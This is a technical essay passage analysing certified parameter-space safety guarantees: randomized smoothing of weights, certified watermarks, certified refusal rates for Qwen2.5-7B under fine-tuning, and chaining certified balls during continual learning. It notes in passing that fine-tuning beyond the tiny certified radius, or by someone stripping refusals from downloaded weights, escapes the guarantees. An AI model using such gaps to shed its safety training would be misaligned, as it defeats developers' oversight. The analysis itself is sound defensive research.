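Failures in a minority of the noisy copies don't show up in the median, however bad they are. Suppose 90% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0. At a radius of σ, the median's floor is 1, while the mean's is 0.61. If the share of zeros rises to 20%, the median's floor drops to 0, while the mean's drops only to 0.44.

Both bounds use the 2-norm. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaces Gaussian noise with a different smoothing function to cover other norms, including the largest-entry norm.

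### Sampling error

A developer has to estimate the percentile from n noisy copies. With n = 10,000 and ε = σ, about 1,587 copies should score at or below the true 15.9th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 37. Using the 1,500th lowest score instead of the 1,587th gives a valid floor with 99% confidence, meaning that the procedure sets the floor too high in at most 1% of uses. As with Hoeffding's correction for a box, this 1% chance of error covers every model in the ball at once, but a developer who tries several noise scales and keeps the best result has to divide the 1% among the scales.

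The number of copies also limits the radius. With 99% confidence, the lowest of 10,000 scores is a lower bound on the 0.046th percentile, which corresponds to a radius of 3.3σ. A million copies would increase the radius to only 4.4σ, so certifying a much larger ball requires more noise.

Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples per image and a confidence level of 99.999%. Bansal and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and referred to "sufficient confidence" without giving a number.

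### A certified watermark

Bansal and colleagues protected an ownership watermark like the one in Goldberger and colleagues' test network, but in the much larger ResNet-18. Their score was the accuracy on the secret images, which they call triggers. When training on triggers, they added noise to the parameters, averaged over 100 draws, and raised the noise scale in steps to σ = 1.

The table gives the certified results for triggers with text printed over the image. The last column shows how far a gradient-guided attack within the same radius could lower the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

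| Radius | Percentile | Certified trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10 photos | Certified trigger accuracy, MNIST digits | Lowest ordinary accuracy found, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.1 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.4 | 34.5 | 100% | 95% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 27.4 | 100% | 47% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 21.2 | 93% | 3% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 15.9 | 51% | 0% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 11.5 | 5% | 0% | 56.1% |

The certified accuracy falls steeply because noise tends to leave the watermark either intact or almost gone. In the CIFAR-10 column, read as percentiles, nearly three-quarters of the noisy copies kept the whole watermark, and roughly one in nine scored 5% or less on it.

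Training with more noise gives a larger certificate but a less accurate classifier. The CIFAR-10 model labelled 89.3% of ordinary test images correctly when trained without noise, 86.0% with σ = 1, and 84.2% with σ = 1.2. As the noise increased, the certified trigger accuracy at radius 1 rose from 51% to 98%. Training at σ = 1.5 failed with the same settings.

Radii above 1.8 can matter, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that they are meaningless. At radius 1.8, the attack in the last column reduced ordinary accuracy to 8.4%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and they argue that no one would steal such a model. But that accuracy comes from searching for the most damaging change, whereas a thief would look for one that keeps the model useful. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters further than 1.8 within one epoch, and some of the fine-tuned copies were more accurate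 than the original.

The noise scale is also puzzling. In a network the size of ResNet-18, noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of over 3,300. Under standard initialisation, the weights in its widest layers start at one or two hundredths, far smaller than the noise added to each. They may grow much larger in training, since the network rescales its features after each layer, but Bansal and colleagues don't report the trained weights' size. If their program scales the noise down before adding it, the true radii are smaller by the same factor.

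Another possibility is that the noisy copies barely work as classifiers. The training never required them to label ordinary photographs. In two of the three watermark types, every trigger image has the same label, so a copy that gave this label to everything would score 100%. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticise certificates for altered inputs with a similar example in *Position*, a classifier that gets a certificate everywhere because it always predicts the same class, which also makes it useless.

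### The smoothed score is not the deployed model's score

Smoothing certifies the median over noisy copies of a model, but the model at the centre may behave differently. Suppose f is 1 everywhere except in a tiny region around one point, where it is 0. The noise almost never lands in that region, so the smoothed score is 1 at every centre, including that point. The model at that point can therefore have a valid certificate and still fail when run without noise.

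The smoothed and plain scores sometimes differed widely in the watermark experiments. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the smoothed trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 100%, but the same model without noise scored 9.4%. An ordinary watermark, trained without noise, did slightly better at 17.2%. One attack that combined copying with regularisation had the opposite effect, reducing the smoothed score to 0% but leaving the plain score at 27%. These models had moved well beyond the certified radius, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they show that the watermark can fail almost completely in the model people would use, even when the smoothed score is perfect.

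This gap is tolerable for a watermark. The owner checks whether a model is stolen by obtaining its parameters, adding noise and computing the smoothed score, which the certificate covers. But a safety certificate has to protect the model's users, who normally run it without noise.

### Refusals in place of trigger images

If the score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a floor under the median is also too weak. It allows almost half of the noisy copies around the new centre to fail. The lemma that Chiang and colleagues prove works for any percentile, so a developer can ask for more, but the number of samples rises quickly. The next table assumes a radius of σ and 99% confidence:

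| Copies that may fail after the change | Copies that may fail before it | Copies to test, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 27 |
| 5% | 0.41% | about 1,130 |
| 1% | 0.044% | about 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.0022% | about 214,000 |

A one-off test of this kind is practical for a small language model. If 10,000 noisy copies each answer 100 prompts with replies of 100 tokens, they generate 100 million tokens in total. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that might take a few hours on one modern data-centre chip. Certifying the mean takes less compute, because each sample needs only one noisy copy and one randomly chosen prompt, but it limits only the average failure rate over the list of prompts. Seferis and colleagues, who smooth images instead of parameters, argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be enough, with little loss of radius. But 100 copies can't certify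 a median beyond 1.7σ, about half the limit for 10,000.

Chen and colleagues used parameter smoothing to certify the safety of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 100,000 replies to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and reported with 99% confidence that noisy copies of the model reply safely at least 90% of the time on average. The bound for the mean then limits how far any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, can lower this rate.

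The resulting radius is tiny, and its exact value is unclear. The paper gives the noise scale σ behind the guarantee as 0.003 in one place, 0.03 in another, and 0.01 in the test settings. With σ = 0.003 and a 90% safety rate, the floor falls to 50% at a distance of 0.0038. Yet the paper lists a guaranteed region of about 0.01, where the same formula gives a floor of only 2%. The 0.01 figure would make sense if all 100,000 replies had been safe and a 50% floor were acceptable, because the radius would then be 0.0116. In all of these cases, the radius is smaller than every fine-tuning change the paper reports.

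Raising σ would enlarge the ball, but the noisy model must still work. In one random direction, Qwen's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise scale of 0.003, and to zero at 0.006. If the scales in the two experiments are comparable, a copy with σ = 0.01 would refuse harmful requests but be unable to write working code. They may not be comparable, because the sample replies at σ = 0.01 are fluent. Either way, a useful specification would also require the noisy copies to answer harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score, just as a constant classifier can get a perfect watermark score.

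Training with noise on the parameters can make a model more tolerant of such noise. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with noise of σ = 0.01. Without noise, its loss was 3.11, slightly worse than the 3.05 of a normally trained model. With noise of σ = 0.035, its loss was 3.52, while the normally trained model's was 7.41. They tried this only at one size, so whether it works for much larger models is an open question.

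### Who has to add the noise

The guarantee covers users only if the provider serves the smoothed model. The simplest way is to draw fresh noise for every reply. Each reply to a listed prompt then comes from a random noisy copy of the model, and the bound for the mean limits the average chance of a harmful reply. This takes a lot of compute, because a server normally handles many users' requests with one copy of the weights. A provider could instead redraw the noise every hour, but failures would then come in clusters, and an attacker could keep probing until a bad copy appeared.

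Chen and colleagues suggest that a single draw of noise is usually enough in practice. Their theoretical support for this requires the unsmoothed score to have a Lipschitz constant, which a count of safe replies doesn't have. An average safety rate of 90% still gives the weaker guarantee that at most one draw in five can produce unsafe replies to more than half of the prompts.

The noise must also be independent of the parameter change. If a developer publishes one noisy copy and a user fine-tunes it, the user's change can depend on the noise already in the weights, and the proof no longer applies. Someone has to add new noise after the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can do this, but a person who downloads the weights to remove the model's refusals has no reason to.

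Other recent defences put the noise elsewhere. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to fine-tuning data and test inputs to counter backdoors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt, and its guarantee relies on a measured estimate of how often such changes fail to stop an attack. Neither guarantee covers changes made to a model's weights after it has passed its tests.

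## How the radius depends on the number of parameters

Whether certified balls can work for large models depends on how three easily confused quantities change with the number of parameters, d: the radius r, the noise per parameter that fits inside the ball, and the share of random changes that a norm check accepts. Suppose the radius is 0.05 whatever the model's size. The ball then has room for random noise of about 0.005 per parameter in a model with 100 parameters, but only 0.00005 in a model with a million. If random changes have noise of 0.001 per parameter, the check accepts practically all of them for the small model and none for the large one.

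### The length of random noise

Suppose a random change G adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. Its squared length is the sum of d squared entries. Each squared entry averages σ², so the sum averages σ²d. The fluctuations of the entries largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only σ²√(2d). Taking the square root gives

$$\|G\|_2\approx\sigma\sqrt d,\quad\text{with a standard deviation of about }\sigma/\sqrt2.$$

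The typical length of a random change grows with √d, but the spread stays at about 0.7σ. The typical length is 15.5σ with 240 parameters and 1,123σ with 1,261,568. Random changes therefore lie in a thin shell. A ball slightly larger than the shell contains nearly all of them, and a slightly smaller ball contains almost none.

The exact share comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of d squared standard normal numbers. Scrivens's companion paper gives the formula

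$$P(\text{accept})=P\!\left(\chi^2_d<\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For the robot controller with d = 240 and r = 0.00731, it gives:

| Noise scale σ | Typical length of a change | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00033 | 0.0051 | All but fewer than one in 10¹⁷ |
| 0.00043 | 0.0067 | 98% |
| 0.00047 | 0.0073 | 55% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 11% |
| 0.0006 | 0.0093 | Less than one in a million |
| 0.01 | 0.155 | About one in 10²⁶⁸ |

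Scrivens used σ = 0.00033 in the run where the check accepted all 500 proposals, as the formula predicts. An appendix to the same paper gives an acceptance rate of about 50% for that σ, but a 50% rate would need σ ≈ 0.00047. For σ = 0.01 the appendix gives a rate below 10⁻⁶, which is correct, but the actual rate is far lower still.

When σ equals r/√d, the check accepts about half of the changes at any large d. Scrivens chose this noise scale for a simulated arm with 496 parameters and a simulated swimmer with 1,408. The check accepted 107 of 200 changes for the arm and 105 of 200 for the swimmer, and the formula predicts about 102. The acceptance rate depends on the chosen noise, so it can't be used to judge whether the ball is large or small. In high dimensions, the rate is also very sensitive to the noise scale. Scrivens's companion paper reports a rate of 35.2% for the GPT-2 adapter with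 147,456 parameters. If all the changes had the same noise scale, reducing it by half a percent would have raised the rate to 99%, and increasing it by half a percent would have cut the rate to 0.1%.

This loss affects only random proposals. A gradient step of length r/2 passes the check however many parameters the model has. In his gradient-guided experiment, Scrivens set the step size to r/(2√d), about 3% of the radius, although the check would have accepted much longer steps.

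### The scaling experiment

Scrivens built balls around seven recurrent controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters. For each controller, he calculated one radius from a sampled Lipschitz constant and another from an analytical constant based on sensitivities along the centre controller's own path. He also listed σ*, the largest noise scale at which the check still accepts a useful share of changes.

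| d | Sampled L | Analytical L | Sampled radius | Analytical radius | σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 | 0.00686 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 | 0.00169 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 | 0.00185 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 | 0.00070 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 0.0562 | 0.00008 | 0.00056 |
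| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 |

The sampled radius has no clear trend. It stays between 0.024 and 0.063, and a power law fitted to the seven values has an exponent of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.09. The analytical radius falls about 290-fold, with an exponent of −0.98, so it shrinks roughly as 1/d. Most of that fall comes from the analytical constant, which grows as d^0.90. The rest comes from the margin, which happens to be smaller for the larger controllers.

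Scrivens reports that σ* falls as d^−0.54 and lists this law among his empirical discoveries beyond theory. But most of the exponent follows from the geometry of Gaussian noise. Every σ* in the table is the sampled radius divided by √d, and that division contributes −0.50. The trend in the sampled radius contributes the other −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The law also doesn't apply to the certificates he describes as proved, because they use the analytical radius, while σ* uses the sampled one, which is 766 times larger at d = 17,408. Dividing the analytical radius by √d instead gives a noise scale that falls roughly as d^−1.5, from 0.001 for the smallest controller to 0.0000002 for the largest.

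The flat sampled radius is probably an artefact, because random probes detect only a fraction of the steepest slope, and that fraction shrinks as 1/√d. If the true constant grew as √d, the sampled constant would therefore stay flat. After correcting for this, the radius would fall as about d^−0.54 and the noise scale would fall as about 1/d. The analytical constants grow even faster, but part of that growth may come from looseness in how the sensitivities are combined, so the true trend remains uncertain.

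His four feedforward controllers follow a different pattern. Their listed analytical constant stays at 45.7 from 130 to 4,610 parameters, so the radius falls only from 0.0104 to 0.0054, entirely because the margins differ. The constant may be wrong for two of the controllers, but the pattern doesn't support a universal law.

The relationship between radius and number of parameters is less regular across tasks. The sampled radius is 0.101 for the simulated arm with 496 parameters, 0.0153 for the swimmer with 1,408, and 0.375 for a simulated runner with 1,824.

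### When the radius itself shrinks

The linear score w·x shows why no single law relates the radius to the number of parameters. Its certified radius is the margin divided by the Euclidean norm of the feature vector x, so for a fixed margin, adding parameters shrinks the ball only if it increases that norm. The next table keeps the margin at 2 and increases the number of weights from 100 to 10,000. The box columns give the largest amount by which all the weights can change at once.

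| Features | Radius, d = 100 | Radius, d = 10,000 | Box half-width, d = 100 | Box half-width, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Length 1, spread evenly | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Length 1, all in one entry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If every new feature has the same size as the old ones, the feature vector's length grows as √d and the radius falls as 1/√d. If the vector's length stays fixed, the radius doesn't change. A margin that grew with d would also help, and in the first case a margin proportional to √d would keep the radius constant.

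In a neural network, the relevant length is that of the vector entering a layer, which has far fewer entries than the layer has weights. For example, a layer with 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs has 12.8 million weights, but if each input has a typical size of 1, the incoming vector has a length of only about 60. If the later layers' response stays the same as the network widens, the radius for this layer's weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, or to the fourth root of the number of weights.

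Research on optimisers studies the same sensitivities, because the best learning rate also depends on how strongly a network responds to changes in its weights. In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, Xu, Li and Lu (2026) bound the loss's sensitivity for feedforward networks. Their bounds get worse as the network widens under standard matrix norms, but stay the same at every width under norms that average over features instead of adding them up, provided the weights remain bounded in the same norm.

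Even if L is constant in such a norm, the distance each weight can move may still shrink as the network gets wider, because the norm itself can depend on width. In one of the norms that Xu and colleagues recommend, the size of a change to a matrix of width w is w times the change's largest entry. A radius of ρ therefore allows each weight to move by at most ρ/w, which is ρ divided by the square root of the number of weights in the matrix, w².

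Curvature can bring back some dependence on width, because a certificate needs a slope limit that holds throughout the ball. For the norm behind Muon, a recent optimiser, Xu and colleagues find that the curvature can grow as √w in the worst case, where w is the width, even though the slope limit does not grow. If m is the margin and H the curvature limit, the radius approaches √(2m/H) for large H, so in that worst case it shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the width. Making the network 100 times wider would divide the radius by about three.

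Depth can be much more damaging, since every later layer may magnify a change. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) analyses networks in which each of K layers adds its result to its input after scaling the result by β/K, where β is a constant. A difference then grows by at most a factor of 1 + Cβ/K per layer, where C limits the layer's response. Over the whole network, this gives

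$$\left(1+\frac{C\beta}{K}\right)^K\le e^{C\beta},$$

which doesn't grow with K. Each layer's own weight change has the same scaling, so changing all K layers also has a bounded effect. Suppose Cβ is 1. An early change in a 28-layer network can then grow at most 2.6-fold on its way through the other 27 layers. If every layer could instead double a difference, it could grow 134 million-fold. A certificate can use this result only for a network with scaled layers, so it is more useful to someone designing a model than to someone certifying an existing one.

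### Why worst-case and random changes diverge

In a model with d parameters, a random change has only about 1/√d of its length in the most harmful direction, so it typically has to be √d times as long as the radius to cause a failure.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight changes the linear score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖. One random change in a thousand eliminates the margin when σ is m/(3.09‖x‖), or r/3.09. The typical change then has length r√d/3.09. The last column below gives this length as a multiple of the radius. The column before it uses a radius of 0.0110 at every size, which is the radius Scrivens used for his Qwen adapter.

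| Parameters | √d | Noise per parameter that fills a ball of radius 0.0110 | Length at which 0.1% of random changes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (robot controller) | 15.5 | 0.0007 | 5 radii |
| 147,456 (GPT-2 adapter) | 384 | 0.00003 | 124 radii |
| 1,261,568 (Qwen adapter) | 1,123 | 0.00001 | 363 radii |
| 7.6 billion (all Qwen weights) | 87,178 | 0.00000013 | 28,200 radii |

The bottom row is hypothetical, because nobody has certified a radius of 0.0110 for all of Qwen's weights. But it shows how much a correct worst-case certificate can understate a model's tolerance to random noise. In this model, random noise 28,000 times longer than the radius would cause a failure only once in a thousand tries, even though certifying any larger radius would be unsound.

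Chen and colleagues calculated a smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B that allows the same comparison. Noise with σ = 0.003 on each weight has a total length of about 260, which is 68,000 times the distance of 0.0038 at which the proved safety rate falls from 90% to 50%.

Larger models may tolerate more noise per parameter. Chen and colleagues plotted how six Qwen2.5 models respond to random changes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had only a small region in which its scores stayed flat. Measured by noise per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. If tolerance fell as 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters, the larger model's region should have been about half as wide as the smaller one's.

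This is encouraging for certified balls, because in the linear model the tolerated noise per parameter is proportional to the worst-case radius. A smoothing radius is also proportional to σ, so if the larger model keeps the same safety rate at twice the noise, its ball is twice as large. However, the plots cover one family of models, with one random direction for each, and measure tolerance to random noise only. A real network could tolerate random changes better as it grows while its steepest direction becomes steeper.

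### Converting between balls and boxes

The factor √d also appears when a certificate in one norm has to cover changes measured in another. When every parameter moves by a, the 2-norm distance is a√d, so a box of half-width a fits inside a ball of radius r only if

$$a\le\frac{r}{\sqrt d}.$$

For the robot controller, the certified ball of radius 0.00731 contains a box that allows each parameter to change by ±0.00047. The largest ball inside a certified box of half-width *a* has radius *a*, because the whole change could fall on a single parameter. Converting a ball to a box and back therefore divides the radius by √d.

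A method that certifies a box directly, such as interval arithmetic, avoids the conversion. Random noise is also more likely to stay within a box than within a ball of the same radius, because the box limits only the largest entry of the change, which grows very slowly with d. Half of all Gaussian changes fit in a box of half-width a when σ is about a/3.0 for 240 parameters, a/5.0 for 1.26 million and a/6.5 for 7.6 billion.

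But the largest safe box may be much narrower than the largest safe ball. In the linear example with 10,000 features that all equal 1, the ball has a radius of 0.02 and the box has a half-width of 0.0002. Half of all random changes stay inside the ball at σ = 0.0002, and half stay inside the box at σ = 0.00005. If only one feature is nonzero, the radius and half-width are both 2, and the box allows a σ 25 times as large as the ball does. A box is therefore more useful when sensitivity is concentrated in a few parameters, especially if it allows wider ranges for the others.

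### What the 2020 theorems on smoothing imply

Three papers from 2020 proved limits on smoothing in high dimensions. They were about image classifiers, with d as the number of pixel values. The proofs treat the classifier as an arbitrary function of d numbers, so they also apply to a pass-or-fail safety test that takes a model's d parameters as input.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple example that applies directly to parameters. Suppose a model passes the test when the sum of its parameters stays below a limit. Noise with standard deviation σ on each parameter changes the sum by about σ√d. If the limit is 2σ√d above the centre's sum, 97.7% of noisy copies pass. Raising every parameter by 2σ/√d raises the sum by 2σ√d, so only half of the noisy copies then pass.

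This shift has a 2-norm of 2σ at every d, but its largest entry shrinks as 1/√d. With σ = 0.01 and the adapter's 1.26 million parameters, the shift moves each parameter by 0.000018. The pass rate at the centre can't certify a larger box, because some function with the same pass rate fails inside it. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit with this dependence on d for any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each parameter.

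*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to every noise distribution, even one that varies from centre to centre, provided that distant points remain distinguishable after the noise is added. The certified radius can then stay constant in the 2-norm as d grows, but in the largest-entry norm it must fall at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves both rates, up to constant factors.

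The other way to certify a fixed box is to increase the noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that the variance of nearly every entry of the noise must then grow in proportion to d, so σ must grow as √d. The paper concludes that dividing the 2-norm radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for a box. Any smoothing method that guarantees a box whose size doesn't depend on d for arbitrary scores, as Ren and colleagues' watermark method appears to, must also use noise that grows this way.

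For images, Blum and colleagues argue that this noise would eventually hide the image, because pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 255. Parameters have no fixed range, but a model still stops working if the noise is too large. Starting from a pass rate of 97.7%, certifying a change of 0.001 to every adapter parameter would require a σ of 0.56, and certifying the same change to all 7.6 billion weights would require a σ of 44. In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B had already lost its coding ability at a σ of 0.006, so the argument also applies to weights.

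These theorems limit what a developer can prove from the pass rate alone when the test could be any function. They don't show that the truly safe region shrinks. Interval arithmetic and Lipschitz bounds use the network's structure and can sometimes prove more. Yang and colleagues also point to an earlier smoothing method that collects extra statistics about the function, although it runs about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports that a later method can certify 2-norm radii that grow as √d.

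Some later work describes a curse of dimensionality even for the 2-norm. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound from Wu and colleagues, under which the certified radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ and does not depend on d. The certified radius falls with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which means reducing σ as the model grows.

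The choice of noise does matter in the 2-norm. Kumar and colleagues prove that if each parameter receives uniform noise between −b and b, no radius of 2b/√d or more can be certified for arbitrary functions, however high the pass rate. For the adapter, that limit is 0.0018b. Uniform noise is bounded, so shifting the parameters yields many noisy copies that the original parameters could never produce, and a test could fail on exactly those copies. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it is unbounded.

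### Fewer parameters and separate radii

Freezing parameters helps because the check no longer has to allow for random noise on them and their slopes no longer count towards the Lipschitz constant. If a smooth score is equally sensitive to every parameter, training only k of the d parameters multiplies the radius by √(d/k) near the centre, and the noise that each trained parameter can take by d/k. For example, training one parameter in 100 would make the radius ten times larger and allow 100 times more noise on each trained parameter. The radius grows less if the trained parameters are unusually influential, but freezing the rest can never reduce it.

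A LoRA adapter's smaller dimension helps with random changes, even though the adapter is not a subset of the original weights. At the same radius, each of the 1.26 million adapter parameters can take 78 times as much noise as each of the 7.6 billion original weights could.

Another approach gives each group of parameters its own Lipschitz constant. Scrivens measured these constants for four small controllers and compared the largest radius for any one group with the radius for the whole network. The last column combines his figures with the sizes of the groups.

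| Controller | Parameters | Group with the largest radius | Gain in radius | Gain in noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 12 units | 240 | 12 time constants | 37× | 165× |
| Recurrent, 48 units | 2,688 | 48 time constants | 9× | 67× |
| Feedforward, 16 units per layer | 386 | 16 first-layer constants | 3.4× | 17× |
| Feedforward, 32 units per layer | 1,282 | 32 first-layer constants | 4.3× | 27× |

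A time constant sets how quickly a recurrent unit's state fades. Changing only the 12 time constants of the smallest controller gives a radius of 0.987, compared with about 0.027 for the whole network. All these figures rely on constants estimated by sampling, so the radii may be too large. The estimates are closer to the truth for small groups of parameters, so the true gains from changing only a small group are probably larger.

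A group's full radius is valid only while every other group stays fixed. If several groups change, they have to share the margin. With a valid constant Lₖ for each group throughout the region, a change is safe if

$$\sum_k L_k\,\|\Delta\theta_k\|<m,$$

where Δθₖ is the change to group k. If the time constants use half of their radius, the other groups together can use only half of the margin. The check remains cheap, since it needs only one norm per group. It also accepts every change in the ordinary ball of radius m/√(ΣLₖ²), plus changes that go further in the less sensitive groups.

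The radius in Scrivens's Qwen experiment is smaller than it needs to be. He divides the margin of 1.0 by the sum of the 28 layers' constants, 90.59, to get a radius of 0.0110. But the radius limits the length of the whole change, so the layers can't all change by the full radius at once, and dividing by the square root of the sum of the squared constants is enough. If all 28 constants are about equal, this raises the radius to 0.058, 5.3 times as large, without new measurements, though the certificate remains conditional.

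Scrivens asks in a companion paper whether the check could stay as fast for certified ellipsoids as it is for a ball. It can if the ellipsoid is aligned with the parameter axes, because the program divides each parameter's change by that parameter's own limit and then computes an ordinary norm. Proving the limits is the hard part, and, as with boxes, a much larger region may add little useful freedom.

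## Linking balls together to follow a model that keeps changing

A system that keeps learning will eventually reach the edge of any fixed region. Elmecker-Plakolm et al. and Anisimov et al. move the parameters back into the certified box after each update. Ball chaining moves the region instead. The developer verifies a model near the edge of the current ball, builds a new ball around it and continues from there.

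### The algorithm

Scrivens starts with a safe controller θ₀ and repeats five steps for each ball k:

1. Measure the safety margin m_k of the current centre θ_k on the operating domain.
2. Estimate the Lipschitz constant L_k from sampled parameter changes around θ_k, and set the radius to r_k = m_k/(2.5L_k).
3. Estimate the gradient of the performance score, propose a small step along it, and accept the new model if it is within r_k of θ_k. Do this 40 or 50 times.
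4. Make the accepted model with the best performance the next centre, θ_{k+1}.
5. Confirm that θ_{k+1} is safe on the operating domain, with a positive margin.

Between verifications, the only check is the distance from θ_k. If 2.5L_k is a valid limit on the slope, every accepted model lies inside a ball of safe models. The new centre is one of these accepted models, so step 5 cannot fail. A failure would therefore prove the limit wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is right, because step 5 tests none of the other accepted models.

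The chain can extend beyond the first ball only because the developer measures the margin again at each new centre. Without a new measurement, the theorem guarantees only a margin of m − La at distance a from the old centre. The new ball would then have radius (m − La)/L = r − a, so it would lie entirely inside the old one.

Each new ball also needs its own valid Lipschitz constant. If each estimate has an independent 99% chance of being high enough, the chance that all the estimates for 42 balls are high enough is only 66%.

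### How far a chain can travel

Each centre lies within one radius of the previous one, so after K balls

$$\|\theta_K-\theta_0\|<\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} r_k .$$

If the Lipschitz constant stays the same and each margin is at most q times the previous one, with q < 1, the sum of the radii is at most r₀/(1 − q). With q = 0.8, the chain stays within five times the first radius, however many balls the developer builds. The chain can extend without limit only if the sum of the radii also grows without limit. This is guaranteed if the margin never falls below some positive value and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded.

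Step 4 chooses the next centre by performance alone, so it does not protect the margin. If the optimiser gains performance by moving closer to unsafe behaviour, later balls will be smaller.

### Earlier work on safe exploration

Robotics researchers were already linking safe regions in this way in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a robot's policy by trial and error while trying to avoid unsafe trials. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt starts with a few parameter settings known to be safe and repeatedly adds others that can be shown to be safe using the Lipschitz condition, until it can add no more.

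Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, give the rule for adding settings. For a fixed starting state and one safety score, a new policy a′ joins the safe set if some known safe policy a satisfies

$$l(a)-L\,\|a-a'\|_1\ge 0,$$

where l(a) is a lower confidence limit on the safety score of a, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the parameters. This is a ball of radius l(a)/L around a. SafeOpt keeps the union of all these balls, while Scrivens's chain keeps only the latest.

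SafeOpt also uses some trials to enlarge the safe set, even if they don't improve performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends this approach to handle several safety constraints at once when tuning robot controllers. A similar rule could help a chain of balls, for example by sometimes choosing the next centre because it has a large margin.

Neither SafeOpt nor ball chaining can cross a gap of unsafe models to reach a separate safe region. GoSafe can, because it monitors the robot's state during a trial and switches to a known safe policy before the robot reaches an unsafe state. Baumann and colleagues demonstrated this on a real pendulum. The method requires that the robot can physically recover when the safe policy takes over, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for a harmful reply that a chat model has already sent.

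SafeOpt's guarantee holds with high probability, but its confidence limits require an upper bound on the unknown score's norm, which measures how irregular the score is. This bound is hard to obtain, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which an invalid one led to significant safety violations. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call the assumption of a known bound a central obstacle to real-world use and propose an algorithm that needs only a Lipschitz constant for its safety guarantee. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes estimating a Lipschitz constant as similarly difficult to estimating the norm.

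### Three chains of controllers

Scrivens ran chains of ten balls on the 240-parameter robot controller and on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm whose controller has 496 parameters. He then added two circular obstacles to Reacher's workspace. The performance gains below are averages over five random seeds, and the other columns describe one run of each kind.

| Run | Average gain | Margin, first to last ball | Radius, first to last ball | Final distance from θ₀ |
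|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a plane | 10.4% | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.0499 to 0.0070 | 0.120 |
| Reacher | 4.31 reward | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 1.430 |
| Reacher with obstacles | 3.21 reward | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | 0.319 |

For the robot on a plane, chaining clearly improved on the 3% gain inside a single ball, but the margin shrank by about 20% per ball on average. If the radii continued to shrink at that rate, all later balls together could add at most about 0.03 to the distance of 0.120. One radius fell from 0.0218 to 0.0054 between neighbouring balls. The margin fell much less, so the estimated Lipschitz constant must have risen about threefold or more, although the two centres were at most 0.022 apart. Either the true slope changes quickly or the estimates are noisy.

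On Reacher without obstacles, the margin grew. Any successful optimiser would have increased it, because performance and safety were the same quantity. The chain was maximising reward, and Scrivens defines a Reacher controller as safe if its average reward is at least −20. He nevertheless calls the growth remarkable and concludes that improvement makes the system safer. The margin roughly doubled while the radius grew tenfold, so lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant account for much of the growth in radius.

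With obstacles, safety and performance could conflict. The margin almost disappeared, and the reward stopped rising at the sixth ball. The last four balls moved the controller only 0.014 further from where it started.

### Unsafe models inside the balls

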